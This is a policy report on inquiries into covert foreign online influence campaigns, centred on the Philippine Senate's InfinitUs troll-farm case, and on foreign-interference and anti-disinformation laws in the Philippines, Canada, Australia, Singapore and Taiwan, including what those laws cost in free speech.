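Platforms can see fake accounts but rarely who is paying for them, whereas an inquiry can start with the client, the contractor and the money. In April 2025 a Philippine Senate committee linked a covert campaign to a named embassy official, a Manila company and a cheque. No platform or AI company had made such a link for a foreign operation in the country. The case has led to no known prosecution. Inquiries in Canada, Australia and Singapore uncovered more about weaknesses in their own governments' defences than about particular operations. Only Singapore quickly turned its inquiry's main proposals into law.

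### What an inquiry can compel

An intelligence agency may know who ordered an influence operation but seldom publishes the proof. An inquiry can question witnesses in public, demand and publish documents, and recommend laws. In the Philippines, either house of Congress can investigate "in aid of legislation", and a committee can detain a witness who defies it but cannot convict anyone of running an influence operation.

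Parliamentary inquiries cannot compel testimony from foreign diplomats or companies with no local presence. Under the 1961 Vienna Convention, diplomats need not testify, so senators in Manila could question the firm the Chinese embassy had hired but not the embassy staff who dealt with it. In 2023 the Chinese messaging service WeChat declined to appear before an Australian Senate committee, which could not force it to because the company had no office in Australia.

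### The contract, the cheque and the monthly reports

In January 2025, Philippine senator Francis Tolentino introduced *P.S. Res. No. 1267*, which directed his Senate committee on maritime zones to investigate a submersible drone that fishermen had found off Masbate island. The inquiry widened to espionage generally, and at its third hearing, on 24 April, Tolentino shifted the focus to InfinitUs Marketing Solutions.

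Senator Francis Tolentino showed an August 2023 service agreement between InfinitUs and the Chinese Embassy. ABS-CBN's *Chinese Embassy hired troll farm to spread disinformation — Tolentino* quotes its terms, under which InfinitUs would handle the embassy's "Social Media issue and pre-crisis management" with the help of "dedicated keyboard warriors". The agreement named Wu Chenqi, the embassy's director for media and public relations, as the embassy's representative. Garcia's *Sen. Francis Tolentino accuses Chinese Embassy of financing troll farms* (2025) identifies the other party as Myka Poynton, InfinitUs's marketing director.

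Tolentino also showed a copy of a cheque for 930,000 pesos (about $16,800) that the embassy drew on the Bank of China's Manila branch on 11 September 2023. Another news site, Rappler, later obtained internal documents describing an operation worth 3.7 million pesos, according to PCIJ's *Rewriting reality* (2025). Four cheques of that size would total 3.72 million pesos, which would fit payment in instalments, but only one cheque has become public.

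*Chinese-funded trolls, other espionage threats bared in Senate* (Bacelonia, 2025) describes monthly reports that InfinitUs allegedly sent to the embassy, with screenshots of posts, account names and engagement figures. The accounts posed as teachers, students, overseas workers and soldiers. They criticised the Typhon missile system that the US Army had deployed in the Philippines. After President Marcos signed a law on maritime zones in November 2024, the accounts reminded readers that his father had been a dictator.

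The size of the network is less certain. Santos (2025), in *Philippine senate inquiry brings up China-funded ‘troll farm’*, reports 330 Facebook accounts and another 30 on X, run by a team of 11, while ABS-CBN gives 330 for both platforms together. Tolentino said the accounts had 53,322 real "friends", or about 160 per account, but the number of people would be lower if some had befriended several accounts. Some reports said that 50,000 Filipinos had been drawn into conversation with trolls, which is a much stronger claim. The figures came from a contractor reporting to its client, so they were probably flattering.

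### The hearing with Paul Li

The next day, InfinitUs called the agreement "unauthenticated, unsigned" and at best a forgery, according to GMA News' *InfinitUs denies contract with Chinese Embassy to ‘hire trolls’*. It accepted that the cheque was genuine but said it was lawful payment for services, and complained that someone had exposed its bank records without authority. China denied any interest in influencing Philippine elections. Jonathan Malaya of the National Security Council answered that "blanket denials will not do", according to ABS-CBN's *NSC urges Chinese embassy to explain alleged payment for ‘keyboard warriors’*.

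On 5 May the committee questioned Paul Li, the firm's chief executive, for three hours. He said InfinitUs was the embassy's public relations company and that he had no connection to politics. He said the contract was "not known to us, was never authorized by us". This denial is a little weaker than the charge of forgery, because an employee could have acted alone.

Li said the cheque covered an embassy awards event at the Manila Hotel in June 2023, which Marcos had attended. As evidence, he produced a request for extra money for Covid tests, face masks and face shields, which he said the president's office had required. GMA News' *InfinitUs* reports that Tolentino refused to accept the document because it was dated September 2023, when Covid was no longer a concern. Tolentino accused Li of either trying to confuse the committee or lying outright, according to Inquirer's *PR firm helping Chinese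 Embassy may face treason, senator warns*.

Tolentino's objection was weaker than it sounded, because the Philippines did not lift its public health emergency until July 2023, a month after the event, and suppliers often bill late. The better question is why masks and tests for one event would cost 930,000 pesos. The president's office could have said whether it had asked for the masks and tests.

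The committee had other papers that Li's explanation did not cover. One, in Chinese, required InfinitUs to "conduct public opinion guidance on social media". "Public opinion guidance" is a standard phrase in Chinese official propaganda work, so an embassy would plausibly use it, but a forger could also have learned it from Chinese newspapers.

The hearing also showed that a summoned witness may still refuse to answer. A managing director of the Bank of China declined to answer questions about the cheque, citing bank secrecy. Tolentino replied that a cheque is not a deposit and told him to explain in writing why the committee should not hold him in contempt. The Philippine bank secrecy law of 1955 allows exceptions for impeachments and some court cases, but not for an ordinary Senate inquiry, so a court could have traced the money further than the senators could.

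### What reporters added in October

Reuters obtained the August 2023 contract and the firm's work reports and interviewed two former employees. It then matched the documents to specific accounts, which the committee had not done in public. One undated report to the embassy recorded comments that InfinitUs's accounts had left on the embassy's social media pages. Reuters traced those comments to at least ten fake Facebook accounts. One of them, "Vince Dimaano", had praised China three times when the ambassador asked Filipinos in November 2021 what they liked about the country.

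The accounts dated from autumn 2020, almost three years before the contract, and InfinitUs had put little effort into them. One used a stock photograph labelled "handsome Asian man". "Vince" and two other accounts posted nearly identical business reviews. The accounts also spread negative articles about Western vaccines and praised China's Sinovac, while the US military was using its own accounts to spread the opposite message to Filipinos.

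The former employees revealed that InfinitUs had also created Ni Hao Manila, an outlet that looked Filipino-run. It had about 300,000 followers on TikTok and 115,000 on YouTube, and posted videos that praised China's navy and criticised security cooperation with the United States. One former employee said the firm had bought likes and followers for it. The firm's hidden role may be the most important finding, because viewers of a news and culture channel don't expect an embassy's contractor to be running it.

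InfinitUs also reported an "aggressive comment campaign" in November 2024 against Robert Ace Barbers, a congressman who supported the maritime law. His posts typically drew several dozen comments, but late that month they drew hundreds, many of them unsupported accusations of crime. The firm gave no examples, so only the timing links those comments to the campaign it reported.

Meta confirmed that the ten accounts Reuters had pointed out broke its rules, and removed them. TikTok removed fake followers from Ni Hao Manila after Reuters contacted it too. Tolentino had shown posts by some of the same accounts in a televised hearing more than five months earlier. It is not publicly known whether the committee or the National Security Council sent Meta the list. They should have, because a platform could have checked the account names within a day, unlike the rest of the evidence.

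### What remains unproved

There is strong evidence that InfinitUs ran fake accounts while working for the embassy. It consists of company papers, matching accounts, two former employees and a cheque that the firm admits is real. But no court has tested the contract, and nobody has published evidence that embassy staff approved individual posts. Reporters have publicly confirmed about ten of the roughly 330 accounts in the firm's papers.

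There is even less evidence about the campaign's effect on the election of 12 May 2025. Malaya told the committee that China was supporting certain candidates and that the council had already identified them, but said he would name them only in closed session. He also said that money was "perfectly possible". PCIJ reported that the president's office ordered an investigation, but the public has not seen the names or the proof. Filipinos appear to have been unreceptive to the campaign. In February 2025, 78 per cent told the pollster Social Weather Stations that they supported candidates who asserted Philippine sovereignty against China.

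Those figures also help explain the hearings. Tolentino was seeking re-election as a critic of China, and he held one hearing 18 days before the vote and the other a week before. Malaya named him as one of the campaign's targets, and Tolentino told reporters that his warm reception in markets did not match his poll numbers. As chairman, he was badly placed to judge the evidence because he was also a candidate and an alleged victim. He lost his seat. The October reporting supported most of his central claim, so his interest in the case did not make the papers false. But that interest gave the embassy an easy reply, and the rushed hearings left questions unanswered that a slower inquiry could have settled.

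### Why nobody has gone to court

Tolentino said his committee's report would recommend treason charges against the firm's Filipino executives and espionage charges against the foreigners. Bombo Radyo's *House Backs Treason, Espionage Charges vs. Infinitus Marketing Solutions* reports support from Representative Rufus Rodriguez, a lawyer. The Congress and Tolentino's term both ended on 30 June, eight weeks after Li's testimony. The next day, China barred Tolentino from entering the country.

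The treason charges were a poor fit because Philippine law defines treason as waging war on the country or helping its enemies, and the Philippines is not at war with China. Analysts quoted by Robles in *Calls for sanctions as Philippine probe accuses Chinese embassy of influence campaign* pointed to an 84-year-old law on subversive acts in peacetime and to the expulsion of embassy staff. PCIJ (2025) explains that this law and an older article of the penal code were written for spies who stole paper documents. The country's current spy trials mostly concern people accused of photographing sensitive sites.

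On the day of the first InfinitUs hearing, Malaya said that no law covered such work and hoped the election commission might find a regulation to use. He also said the National Bureau of Investigation had promised to investigate, starting with the local company. There is no public record of charges against InfinitUs or Li since then. In May 2026 the bureau's director, Melvin Matibag, said it had "no legal basis" to pursue troll farms (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*). His staff had taken down more than 2,000 fake accounts with Meta's help and charged some of the people behind them, but he said the law was clearest on accounts used for scams.

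Exposing the method did not end it either. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2026) reports that fake Facebook accounts amplified the embassy's open attacks on the center in early 2026.

### The House hearings on fake news

Three committees of the Philippine House of Representatives, covering public order, information technology and public information, held joint hearings on fake news from February 2025. A speech by Representative Robert Ace Barbers about paid trolls and vloggers had prompted the hearings. The committees invited about 40 online commentators, many of them supporters of former president Rodrigo Duterte. Most stayed away from the first hearing, and several asked the Supreme Court to stop the inquiry on free speech grounds. After the committees threatened them with contempt, some came in March and apologised for false posts.

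The House hearings revealed less about foreign operations than the Senate did with a single contract. Most of the witnesses posted under their own names, and reading their posts aloud could not show whether anyone was secretly paying them. The president's allies controlled the House, and the witnesses were mostly his critics. That June, OpenAI disclosed High Five, a campaign that used ChatGPT to praise Marcos. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) describes the new penalties that lawmakers were still proposing a year later.

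### Canada's judge with access to secrets

Canada's inquiry was slower, better protected from party politics and far better informed. In September 2023, after leaks about Chinese interference in the 2019 and 2021 elections, the government appointed Marie-Josée Hogue, a Quebec appeal court judge, on terms that all the main parties accepted. She spent a year and a half reading top secret documents and hearing more than 150 witnesses, some in closed session. Her final report, released in January 2025, runs to 860 pages in seven volumes, according to CTV News' *Canada lacks the tools to counter existential threat of disinformation*.

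Hogue found that foreign states had tried to interfere but that Canada's institutions remained "robust", and she saw "no evidence of traitors" in Parliament, as Newsday reported. Her access to secret information let her trace what happened to warnings inside the government, which a committee working from public papers could not have done. Some reports from CSIS, the domestic intelligence service, never reached the people they were meant for, and in some cases nobody could establish who had read them. A warning from OpenAI or an ally can also fail to reach the people who need it.

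The Foreign Interference Commission's *Recommendations to Better Protect Against Foreign Interference in Canada’s Democratic Institutions* (2025) explains that nobody has the task of monitoring the domestic internet for foreign disinformation between federal elections. During elections, a small unit in the foreign ministry does this, although domestic monitoring is outside the ministry's mandate. Commissioner Hogue recommended a legal framework for collecting public online material while respecting privacy. She also asked the government to consider creating a body to collect it, possibly with authority to deal directly with platforms. She ruled out monitoring all social media or people's private messages.

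Hogue's best-known conclusion, that information manipulation is "the single biggest risk to our democracy", is harder to defend. DFRLab's *An existential threat* (2025) put that line at the centre of its analysis. Global News objected that her report never explains why disinformation is worse than secret money, pressure on nomination races or the intimidation of diaspora communities. Stephanie Carvin, a security scholar at Carleton University, found the prominence of disinformation striking given how little the public hearings had discussed it. The objection is fair, because Hogue's evidence that most false material spreads online doesn't show how much harm it does. The gap in monitoring is a stronger finding because it doesn't depend on how the threats are ranked.

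Parliament passed Canada's main foreign interference law in June 2024, during the inquiry, so the law did not result from Hogue's final report. In October 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) was still "carefully considering" her recommendations. On 26 March 2026 it introduced the Strong and Free Elections Act, which became law on 18 June. The Government of Canada (2026) describes the new law's changes as "targeted, priority amendments" to the elections act that follow proposals from Hogue and election officials.

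One of Hogue's complaints about the old act was that its penalties were too small. The highest administrative fine for a company was C$5,000, about a fifth of the value of the one cheque InfinitUs admits receiving.

Most of her proposals needed new institutions, and progress on those is poor. *Ottawa's Election Security Fix Is Too Little, Too Late*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists an open-source intelligence agency, a published foreign interference strategy and a plan for informing the public among the missing measures.

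Some changes didn't need a law. Since 2019 a panel of five senior Canadian civil servants has decided whether to warn the public about threats during an election campaign. Its threshold was so high that Hogue suggested options short of a full public announcement. Before the 2025 election the government told the panel to consider every available action, including speaking to the public earlier, according to testimony published by the Government of Canada. That April officials told Canadians that a popular WeChat account linked to the Chinese Communist Party had pushed posts about Mark Carney, the prime minister. Hogue's final report had come out less than three months earlier, so this was probably the fastest practical result of any of these inquiries.

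### Australia's committee and the platforms

In November 2022, the Australian Senate set up a select committee on foreign interference through social media, continuing the work of an earlier committee. Its chair, James Paterson, was an opposition senator, so the government did not control its agenda. The committee worked mainly from submissions and public hearings. Parliament sends most classified matters to a separate joint committee on intelligence.

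The committee questioned executives from TikTok, Meta, Google and other platforms, and reported in August 2023 with 17 recommendations. The report treated online foreign interference as a serious security threat and focused mostly on TikTok and WeChat, whose parent companies are subject to Chinese law. It uncovered no operation comparable to InfinitUs. The earlier committee had found in 2021 that no single agency was responsible for countering online interference, and Hogue later found much the same in Canada.

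Its main proposal was a set of transparency duties for large platforms, which would have to keep an office in Australia, label state media, disclose the influence operations they found and governments' instructions about content, and open their data to outside researchers. Companies that failed to comply would face fines, and the home affairs minister could ban repeat offenders as a last resort, subject to parliamentary review. The proposal resembles what Manila asked of Meta in April 2026, but adds penalties.

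Parliament had not enacted these duties by the May 2025 election. The government had removed TikTok from official devices before the committee reported. In November 2024 it dropped a separate misinformation bill, which would have let the media regulator demand information from platforms, because the Senate would not pass it. The committee's proposal was narrower and had more merit, since it required companies to disclose what they do and did not involve judging whether posts are true.

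### Singapore's committee and its quick results

In January 2018 Singapore's parliament appointed a select committee on "deliberate online falsehoods", with eight members from the governing People's Action Party, one from the opposition and one nominated member without a party. The committee received 169 written submissions and heard 65 people and organisations over eight days of public hearings in March. It also received a confidential briefing from a security agency. Its September report concluded that foreign states had run disinformation operations against Singapore, but the committee did not publish the details, so outsiders could not check this finding.

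The committee made 22 recommendations, and the government acted on the main ones. Parliament passed a law on online falsehoods in May 2019, less than eight months after the report, and a law on foreign interference in October 2021. This speed owed more to the government's majority than to the strength of the evidence. K Shanmugam, the minister who steered both laws through parliament, had sat on the committee.

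The hearings also showed how a government can use an inquiry against a critic. Shanmugam questioned the historian Thum Ping Tjin for nearly six hours after Thum argued in a submission that the governing party had spread falsehoods about the detention of left-wing opponents in the 1960s. The dispute did not concern foreign accounts. Researchers in a small country may hesitate to give evidence if they expect the same treatment.

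| Inquiry | Mandate | Access to secret material | Main finding on online operations | What became law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine Senate committee, 2025 | A drone, then Chinese espionage in general | Officials offered some names in closed session | Chinese embassy allegedly paid a local firm for hundreds of fake accounts | No law yet against troll farms |
| Hogue Commission, Canada, 2023–25 | Foreign interference in federal elections and democratic institutions | Top secret documents and closed hearings | No body monitors foreign disinformation between elections | Some election law changes, June 2026 |
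| Senate select committee, Australia, 2022–23 | Foreign interference through social media | Mainly public evidence | Platforms disclose too little, and some answer to authoritarian states | Transparency duties not enacted by May 2025 |
| Select committee, Singapore, 2018 | Deliberate online falsehoods | Confidential security briefing | Foreign states had targeted Singapore | Laws of 2019 and 2021 |

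### How much did they learn about AI?

The inquiries learned very little about AI. Singapore's committee finished four years before ChatGPT appeared, and Australia's reported eight months after. A different Australian Senate committee took up AI in 2024, and its interim report on AI in elections that October recommended voluntary codes for watermarking AI-generated material. After the April hearing in Manila, Malaya remarked in passing to reporters that a troll farm using AI needs few people to reach a large audience. Reuters describes no use of AI by InfinitUs, which used older methods, with a team of 11 and stock photographs.

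Hogue went furthest. She wrote that AI had made false material easier and cheaper to produce, and that even experts struggle to recognise deepfakes. She proposed extending the offence of impersonating election candidates and officials to manipulated voices and images, with an exception for satire. She also supported mandatory marks on AI-made election messages, and asked the government to consider requiring news and social media companies to label altered content and help develop a public tool for checking it. More unusually, she proposed funding an AI translation tool so that Canadians who read neither English nor French well could follow professional news.

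The deepfake offence could deter Canadians from making such videos. The labels and the checking tool are less promising, because foreign operators will not label their own work and detection tools still fail on recent video. Her proposals also concentrate on faked pictures and voices, while most of the documented AI use in influence operations is written text, such as comments, translations and internal reports. A candidate can deny a fake video, but when a thousand varied comments come from invented neighbours, there is no impersonated person to deny them.

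An inquiry could get better evidence by questioning AI companies. It could ask OpenAI how many operations targeting the country it had found, whom it had warned and how long it had waited to warn them. OpenAI has offices in Singapore and Sydney, so the Singaporean and Australian parliaments could probably summon its staff. The Philippines would have to invite them, as it did in much of its dealings with Meta.

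### Inquiries in 2026

None of these countries appears to have opened a public inquiry in 2026 on the scale of Hogue's. In February, the Philippine Senate's public information committee questioned Meta about a deepfake and slow removals, but the questioning concerned moderation more than foreign operators. The same month, a Canadian House of Commons committee heard from the deputy foreign minister about election interference. The briefing notes in Global Affairs Canada's *Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs appearance before the Standing Committee on Procedure* (2026) cover the ministry's response to Hogue. Her report had asked the government to account for its progress within a year, and follow-up hearings like this one are an easy way to make sure it does.

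The most sensitive new case is in Manila. In October 2026 the National Security Council said it would investigate alleged Chinese payments to companies linked to the family of Vice-President Sara Duterte (Punongbayan, 2026, *NSC to probe alleged Chinese funding of Duterte-linked firms*). The executive is running the investigation and has no duty to take evidence in public. Duterte is President Marcos's main rival and led polls for the 2028 election that Reuters cited a year earlier. If the allegations are true, Filipinos need to believe the finding, and many won't if it comes only from officials who answer to Marcos. A retired judge with legal power to obtain bank records, working on terms both camps had accepted, would have a better chance of convincing them.

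## Which laws target foreign influence, and what do they cost in free speech?

If the National Security Council proves that China paid companies linked to the Duterte family, Philippine prosecutors may struggle to find a charge that fits. In October 2026 Fretti Ganchoon, a senior lawyer at the Justice Department, told senators that no Philippine law defines or criminalises foreign interference (Murcia, 2026, *DOJ*). Singapore, Taiwan, Australia and Canada do have laws against it.

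The laws best suited to covert campaigns punish people for hiding that they work for a foreign state, regardless of what they post. Laws against false statements miss most of what these campaigns post and pose the greatest risk to free speech. The Philippine House of Representatives has passed a bill that mainly targets false statements, while bills against concealing foreign sponsorship have made little progress.

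### Four triggers and one case

Before prosecutors or ministers can use a law on foreign influence or online falsehood, they must establish the fact that triggers it. The four main triggers are a false statement, a hidden foreign principal (the government, company or person abroad for whom someone acts), inauthentic behaviour, and deceptive AI content in an election.

Suppose an embassy pays a Manila agency to run 300 fake Filipino accounts. An AI model writes comments in Taglish, and the agency's staff post them. Most of the comments are opinions, for example that American missiles make the Philippines a target. Some state facts, and a few make false claims. InfinitUs allegedly did much the same for the Chinese embassy without AI.

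| Trigger | Where it appears | Would it catch the agency? |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Singapore's 2019 falsehoods law, most of House Bill 9465 | Only for the few false posts |
| A hidden foreign principal | Laws in Singapore, Taiwan, Australia and Canada, Senate Bill 2951 | Yes, if prosecutors can prove the embassy's role, though Taiwan's law covers mainly elections and lobbying |
| Inauthentic behaviour | Platform rules, one part of House Bill 9465 | Yes under platform rules, but the bill also requires intent to cause harm |
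| Deceptive AI content in an election | Laws in South Korea and Singapore | No, because the comments are text and do not imitate a real candidate |

AI makes the first trigger harder to use. Criminal laws against lying usually require prosecutors to show that the accused knew a statement was false. If an employee generates 500 comments and posts them unread, there may be no one who knew that a particular comment was false, so prosecutors would have to argue that the agency was reckless. The agency could also tell the model to avoid factual claims.

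The second and third triggers do not depend on how the posts are worded. An embassy's contractor is hiding its client whether a person or a model writes them. The third trigger also covers campaigns with no foreign client, such as High Five, the Philippine firm's campaign of pro-Marcos comments. That helps a country that wants to stop all fake networks, but it also gives the government a power over domestic politics.

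### House Bill 9465

The Digital Media Anti-False Information Act uses versions of all four triggers. Manila Bulletin's *Fake news peddlers beware* (2026) describes offences for knowingly publishing, financing or directing false information; for troll farms and fake-account networks; for undisclosed AI-made images, video and audio; for foreign-backed covert operations; and for impersonating public bodies, media organisations or real people.

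To commit the main offence, a person must know that the information is false or recklessly disregard whether it is true, and must intend to cause either real, provable harm to the public or a grave danger to national security. Those convicted face six to 12 years in prison and a fine of ₱500,000 to ₱2 million (about $8,000 to $32,500). Liking or sharing a post is an offence only if prosecutors prove that the person knowingly took part with the same intent.

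These tests protect honest mistakes, but they also make the bill weak against the agency in the example. Its foreign-influence offence covers people who spread disinformation for a foreign state, so it would not cover paid opinions or true but selective facts. The troll-farm offence fits the agency better, but prosecutors would have to show that the network aimed to cause concrete harm or a national security risk, and a contractor could reply that it wanted to improve China's image.

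The bill would also give platforms several duties that Manila could not get Meta to accept by letter. Platforms would need a legal entity or permanent representative office in the country, and would have to disclose paid political content, publish yearly transparency reports, explain removals and hear appeals. Services that reach at least 10 per cent of the population would face yearly risk assessments and outside audits, and would have to give vetted researchers access to data, which would help Philippine researchers more than any of the criminal offences.

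Ordinary fines for a platform range from ₱1 million to ₱10 million. If Meta earns about $2 billion a year from Filipino users, as estimated earlier, it would earn back the maximum fine in under an hour. For grave or repeated violations, a very large platform could be fined up to 6 per cent of its annual Philippine revenue, or about $120 million for Meta on the same estimate. That is a serious sum, but the EU's 6 per cent applies to worldwide turnover.

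The House passed the bill on 3 June 2026 by 286 votes to three, with seven abstentions, according to Newsbytes.PH's *House passes bill targeting troll farms, fake accounts* (2026). The bill's lead author is Majority Leader Sandro Marcos, the president's son.

### The objections and the sponsors' answers

Human Rights Watch wants lawmakers to withdraw the bill. It argues that officials could use the definition of harm, which can include obstructing essential government functions, against people who criticise a police operation. It also objects that the offence of spreading disinformation "in coordination with" a foreign state could reach groups that have legitimate dealings with foreign officials.

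Its third objection is to the powers of DICT, the department that negotiated with Meta. Each year the department would set the criteria for a "very large" platform, and platforms that met them would have to coordinate with it on removal requests. Anyone could make these requests, including the government. The bill does not provide for an outside body to oversee this. It also requires platforms to open internal data to audits but does not specify how they should protect personal information.

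Lordan Suan, the bill's sponsor, answered critics that it "does not criminalize criticism of government". The bill expressly protects political opinion, satire, investigative reporting, whistleblowing and academic work. *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that Sandro Marcos conceded more to the critics in July, telling reporters that their concerns were "actually very valid" but that the bill's authors did not want to censor anyone.

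The sponsors are right that a conviction would be hard to get, but the critics' better argument is that the bill could harm people before a verdict. In CIVICUS's *PHILIPPINES* (2026), Josalee Deinla of the National Union of Peoples' Lawyers points out that most safeguards apply only after an investigation has begun, so arrest, detention and legal bills can silence people who would eventually win. Cepeda quotes Justin Daduya of Sigla Research Center, a Manila think tank, as saying that the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020 also set a demanding test of intent, and that prosecutors have since used it against government critics.

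Recent cases support this worry. Chua reports that in January 2026 a court convicted the community journalist Frenchie Mae Cumpio of financing terrorism after nearly six years in detention. In another case, police arrested a former broadcaster for cyberlibel over allegedly fabricated medical records of President Marcos. The second case also weakens the argument for a new offence, because the state already had a law to use against a domestic falsehood. It lacks a law against secret work for a foreign government.

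Deinla also objects to how the bill distributes penalties. A speaker faces prison, while a platform that profits from spreading the same material faces warnings and fines. Government agencies must correct their own misleading statements but face no penalty if they don't. She supports the bill's regulation of advertising and recommendation systems.

Sixty-seven newsrooms and more than 80 journalists signed a statement against the bill, according to Cepeda. Danilo Arao, a media professor quoted in *House approves anti-fake news bill on final reading*, warned that people in power sometimes mistake critical analysis for disinformation. Some media advocates would prefer a general law on responsible AI, according to Eco-Business' *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech*. Such a law could be useful for other reasons, but it would not help prosecutors prove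 that an embassy hired a troll farm.

### The bills against hidden sponsors

Since 1979, Philippine law has required people who act for foreign principals, including as public relations counsel or publicity agents, to register with the Justice Department. An embassy's marketing firm appears to fit that description, so failure to register might be a simpler charge than treason. But the law dates from before social media, and there is no sign that prosecutors have used it against InfinitUs.

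Tolentino (2025) proposed a replacement that January, three months before the InfinitUs hearings. His Senate Bill 2951, *An Act Penalizing Foreign Interference in the Philippines*, would punish "covert, deceptive, coercive, or threatening conduct" that is intended to influence politics or carried out without regard to whether it would. This is the right legal test for the agency in the example, because prosecutors would not have to show that any post was false.

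The rest of the drafting is alarming because the main offence applies to a person acting "alone or on behalf of" a foreign principal. Read literally, that wording requires no foreign link, so an anonymous Filipino critic could be guilty of foreign interference. The penalty is life imprisonment, a fine of ₱5 million to ₱10 million, or both.

The bill separately makes it an offence to publish material online for a foreign principal, even openly, with reason to believe that it is likely to "affect diplomatic relations" or reduce public confidence in the authorities. A newspaper that ran a clearly labelled embassy advertisement on its website could break this rule. Foreign principals include any foreigner and any foreign-controlled organisation, and someone who does publicity for a local group with a partial foreign subsidy can count as a foreign agent. Philippine newsrooms that use European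 grants to investigate Chinese networks could therefore face questions about their own funding.

A new council of cabinet members and other senior officials could also order internet providers to block material it thought would do such harm. The blocking provision does not mention a foreign principal or require a court order, and a provider that disobeyed could owe up to ₱500 million. The Philippine telecommunications regulator issued a similar order in 2022, blocking the news site Bulatlat and 25 other websites, and a court did not declare it void until November 2025.

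Tolentino's proposal on money is more useful. The bill would let the Anti-Money Laundering Council examine suspects' bank accounts without a court order, despite the secrecy law that a Bank of China executive cited in the InfinitUs hearing. It does require a court order for wiretaps. Requiring a judge's approval for both would protect innocent customers without much burdening investigators.

Senate Bill 2951 lapsed when that Congress ended in June 2025. Senator Ronald dela Rosa filed Senate Bill 2080, the Counter Foreign Interference Act, on 4 May 2026. It would define and penalise foreign interference and create a council with the same seven fields of work as Tolentino's, according to GMA News' *Bato dela Rosa files 2 bills amid absence in Senate*. Dela Rosa had not attended a session since November 2025, amid claims that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for his arrest,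 so he was in no position to defend the bill in debate.

### Espionage reform

House Bill 9642 would update the spying laws, which date from the 1930s and 1941. The existing laws focus on entering military sites and helping wartime enemies (Basilio, 2026, *Bill modernizing anti-spying law gets House OK on 2nd reading*). The bill would apply in peacetime and cover the unauthorised sharing of any classified matter that could give foreign or domestic actors an advantage. It would also cover unauthorised access to plans of critical infrastructure, with an exception for open sources. Spies could face life in prison without parole and fines of up to ₱20 million.

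Basilio reports in *Philippine House moves to modernize anti-espionage laws* that an earlier draft of the bill let the money-laundering council inspect suspects' accounts without a court order. The version that reached the floor leaves that decision to the Court of Appeals, which must also approve wiretaps. This version is a better model for a foreign interference law than Tolentino's.

The reform would do almost nothing about influence operations, because a contractor can praise China's navy from fake accounts without using any classified documents. Ganchoon told senators that espionage is already a crime and needs a modern definition, while foreign interference is not yet a crime.

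### Where the Senate stands

None of these bills had become law by the end of November 2026. House Bill 9465 went to the Senate's public information committee, which lost its chair in a leadership shake-up in June and had not begun to discuss the disinformation bills by 10 August. In early September, CIVICUS described the bill as still awaiting Senate approval. The same committee had three related Senate bills, one of which would let the Justice Department's cybercrime office order websites blocked or posts removed for harming "national interests", a much broader test than the House bill's.

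The Senate defence committee has moved a little further on espionage, hearing several bills on 15 October. Vicente Sotto III, the Senate president pro tempore, urged changes to a law written for wartime threats (Cayabyab, 2026, *Amendments to ‘archaic’ anti-espionage law sought*).

| Measure | Main target | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| House Bill 9465 | Deliberate falsehood and fake networks | Passed the House 286–3 in June 2026, awaiting the Senate |
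| Senate Bill 2951 | Hidden foreign principals | Lapsed in June 2025 |
| Senate Bill 2080 | Foreign interference | Filed in May 2026 |
| House Bill 9642 | Spying | Passed the House 247–10 in September 2026, with Senate hearings on espionage bills in October |
| Election bill on social media and AI | Election disinformation | Approved by a House committee in November 2026 |

*Bagong anti-espionage law, lusot na sa Kamara* (Soberano, 2026) reports the vote on House Bill 9642. *Regulasyon sa social media at AI sa eleksyon, aprubado na sa komite* (Radyo Pilipinas, 2026) reports that Zia Alonto Adiong, chair of the committee handling the election bill, wants rules in place before the 2028 election and mentioned the possibility of foreign troll networks.

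Of the five, a revised Senate Bill 2080 would do the most against covert foreign campaigns. House Bill 9465 is more likely to pass because the House approved it by a wide margin.

### Singapore's interference law

One of the two main parts of Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act deals with online campaigns. It makes it a crime to publish covertly or deceptively for a foreign principal when the person knows, or should know, that the material is likely to harm certain public interests, such as security or confidence in the government. The most serious form of the offence carries up to 14 years in prison. The home affairs minister can also order platforms to restrict accounts or content on suspicion of foreign involvement, even before a campaign begins.

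The other part lets a registrar designate someone as a "politically significant person" without having to prove a crime. That person must then declare foreign affiliations and larger political donations every year.

The first part took effect in July 2022 and the second in December 2023. Few uses are publicly known, and they differ considerably.

- In December 2023 the authorities designated two local human rights groups, Maruah and Think Centre, which had already been subject to an older law on political donations.
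- In February 2024 they designated Philip Chan, a naturalised businessman born in Hong Kong who had attended political meetings in Beijing. The government said he had shown a willingness to advance foreign interests, but did not charge him.
- In July 2024 the minister ordered X, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok to block 95 accounts for users in Singapore. The government linked them to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese tycoon, and said that 92 of them had posted more than 120 videos about Singapore's change of prime minister.

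The third case is the closest to an influence operation. The minister could act quickly because the order required neither a trial nor proof that each video was false. The case also shows why the law refers to foreign principals instead of foreign states, since Guo was a fugitive from the Chinese government. By the end of 2025, no prosecution under the online offences had become public.

The drawback for free speech is weak review by the courts. Someone who objects to an order about online content can ask the minister to reconsider, then appeal to a tribunal led by a Supreme Court judge, whose members the president appoints on the cabinet's advice. Someone the registrar designates can appeal only to the minister. The ordinary courts can check whether officials followed the procedure but not whether they judged the facts correctly. The government says that public hearings would reveal intelligence.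 That is a fair reason to hear evidence in private, but it does not explain why judges outside the tribunal can't see that evidence too.

A Singaporean version of the embassy's agency would almost certainly break this law. An activist who worked discreetly with a foreign foundation might also break it, because the law defines acting for a foreign principal broadly. A country with less disciplined officials would probably see more abuse of such a law than Singapore has.

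### Taiwan, Australia and Canada

Taiwan's Anti-Infiltration Act took effect in January 2020. It applies to people who act on the instructions, or with the money, of a "foreign hostile force", which in practice means China. It bars them from making political donations, campaigning in elections or referendums, lobbying illegally or disrupting public meetings. Violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to NT$10 million, about $300,000.

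The Act suits cases where an agency attacks a candidate on Beijing's orders, but not those where it spends a year telling Taiwanese that their army would lose a war. Before the January 2024 election, prosecutors used it to detain an online reporter whom they accused of publishing fabricated opinion polls under Chinese direction. Many other investigations concerned subsidised trips to China for local officials and voters, and courts have acquitted a number of those defendants. It is easy to prove that someone accepted a subsidised trip, but prosecutors had more trouble proving that the trips came with instructions about how to vote.

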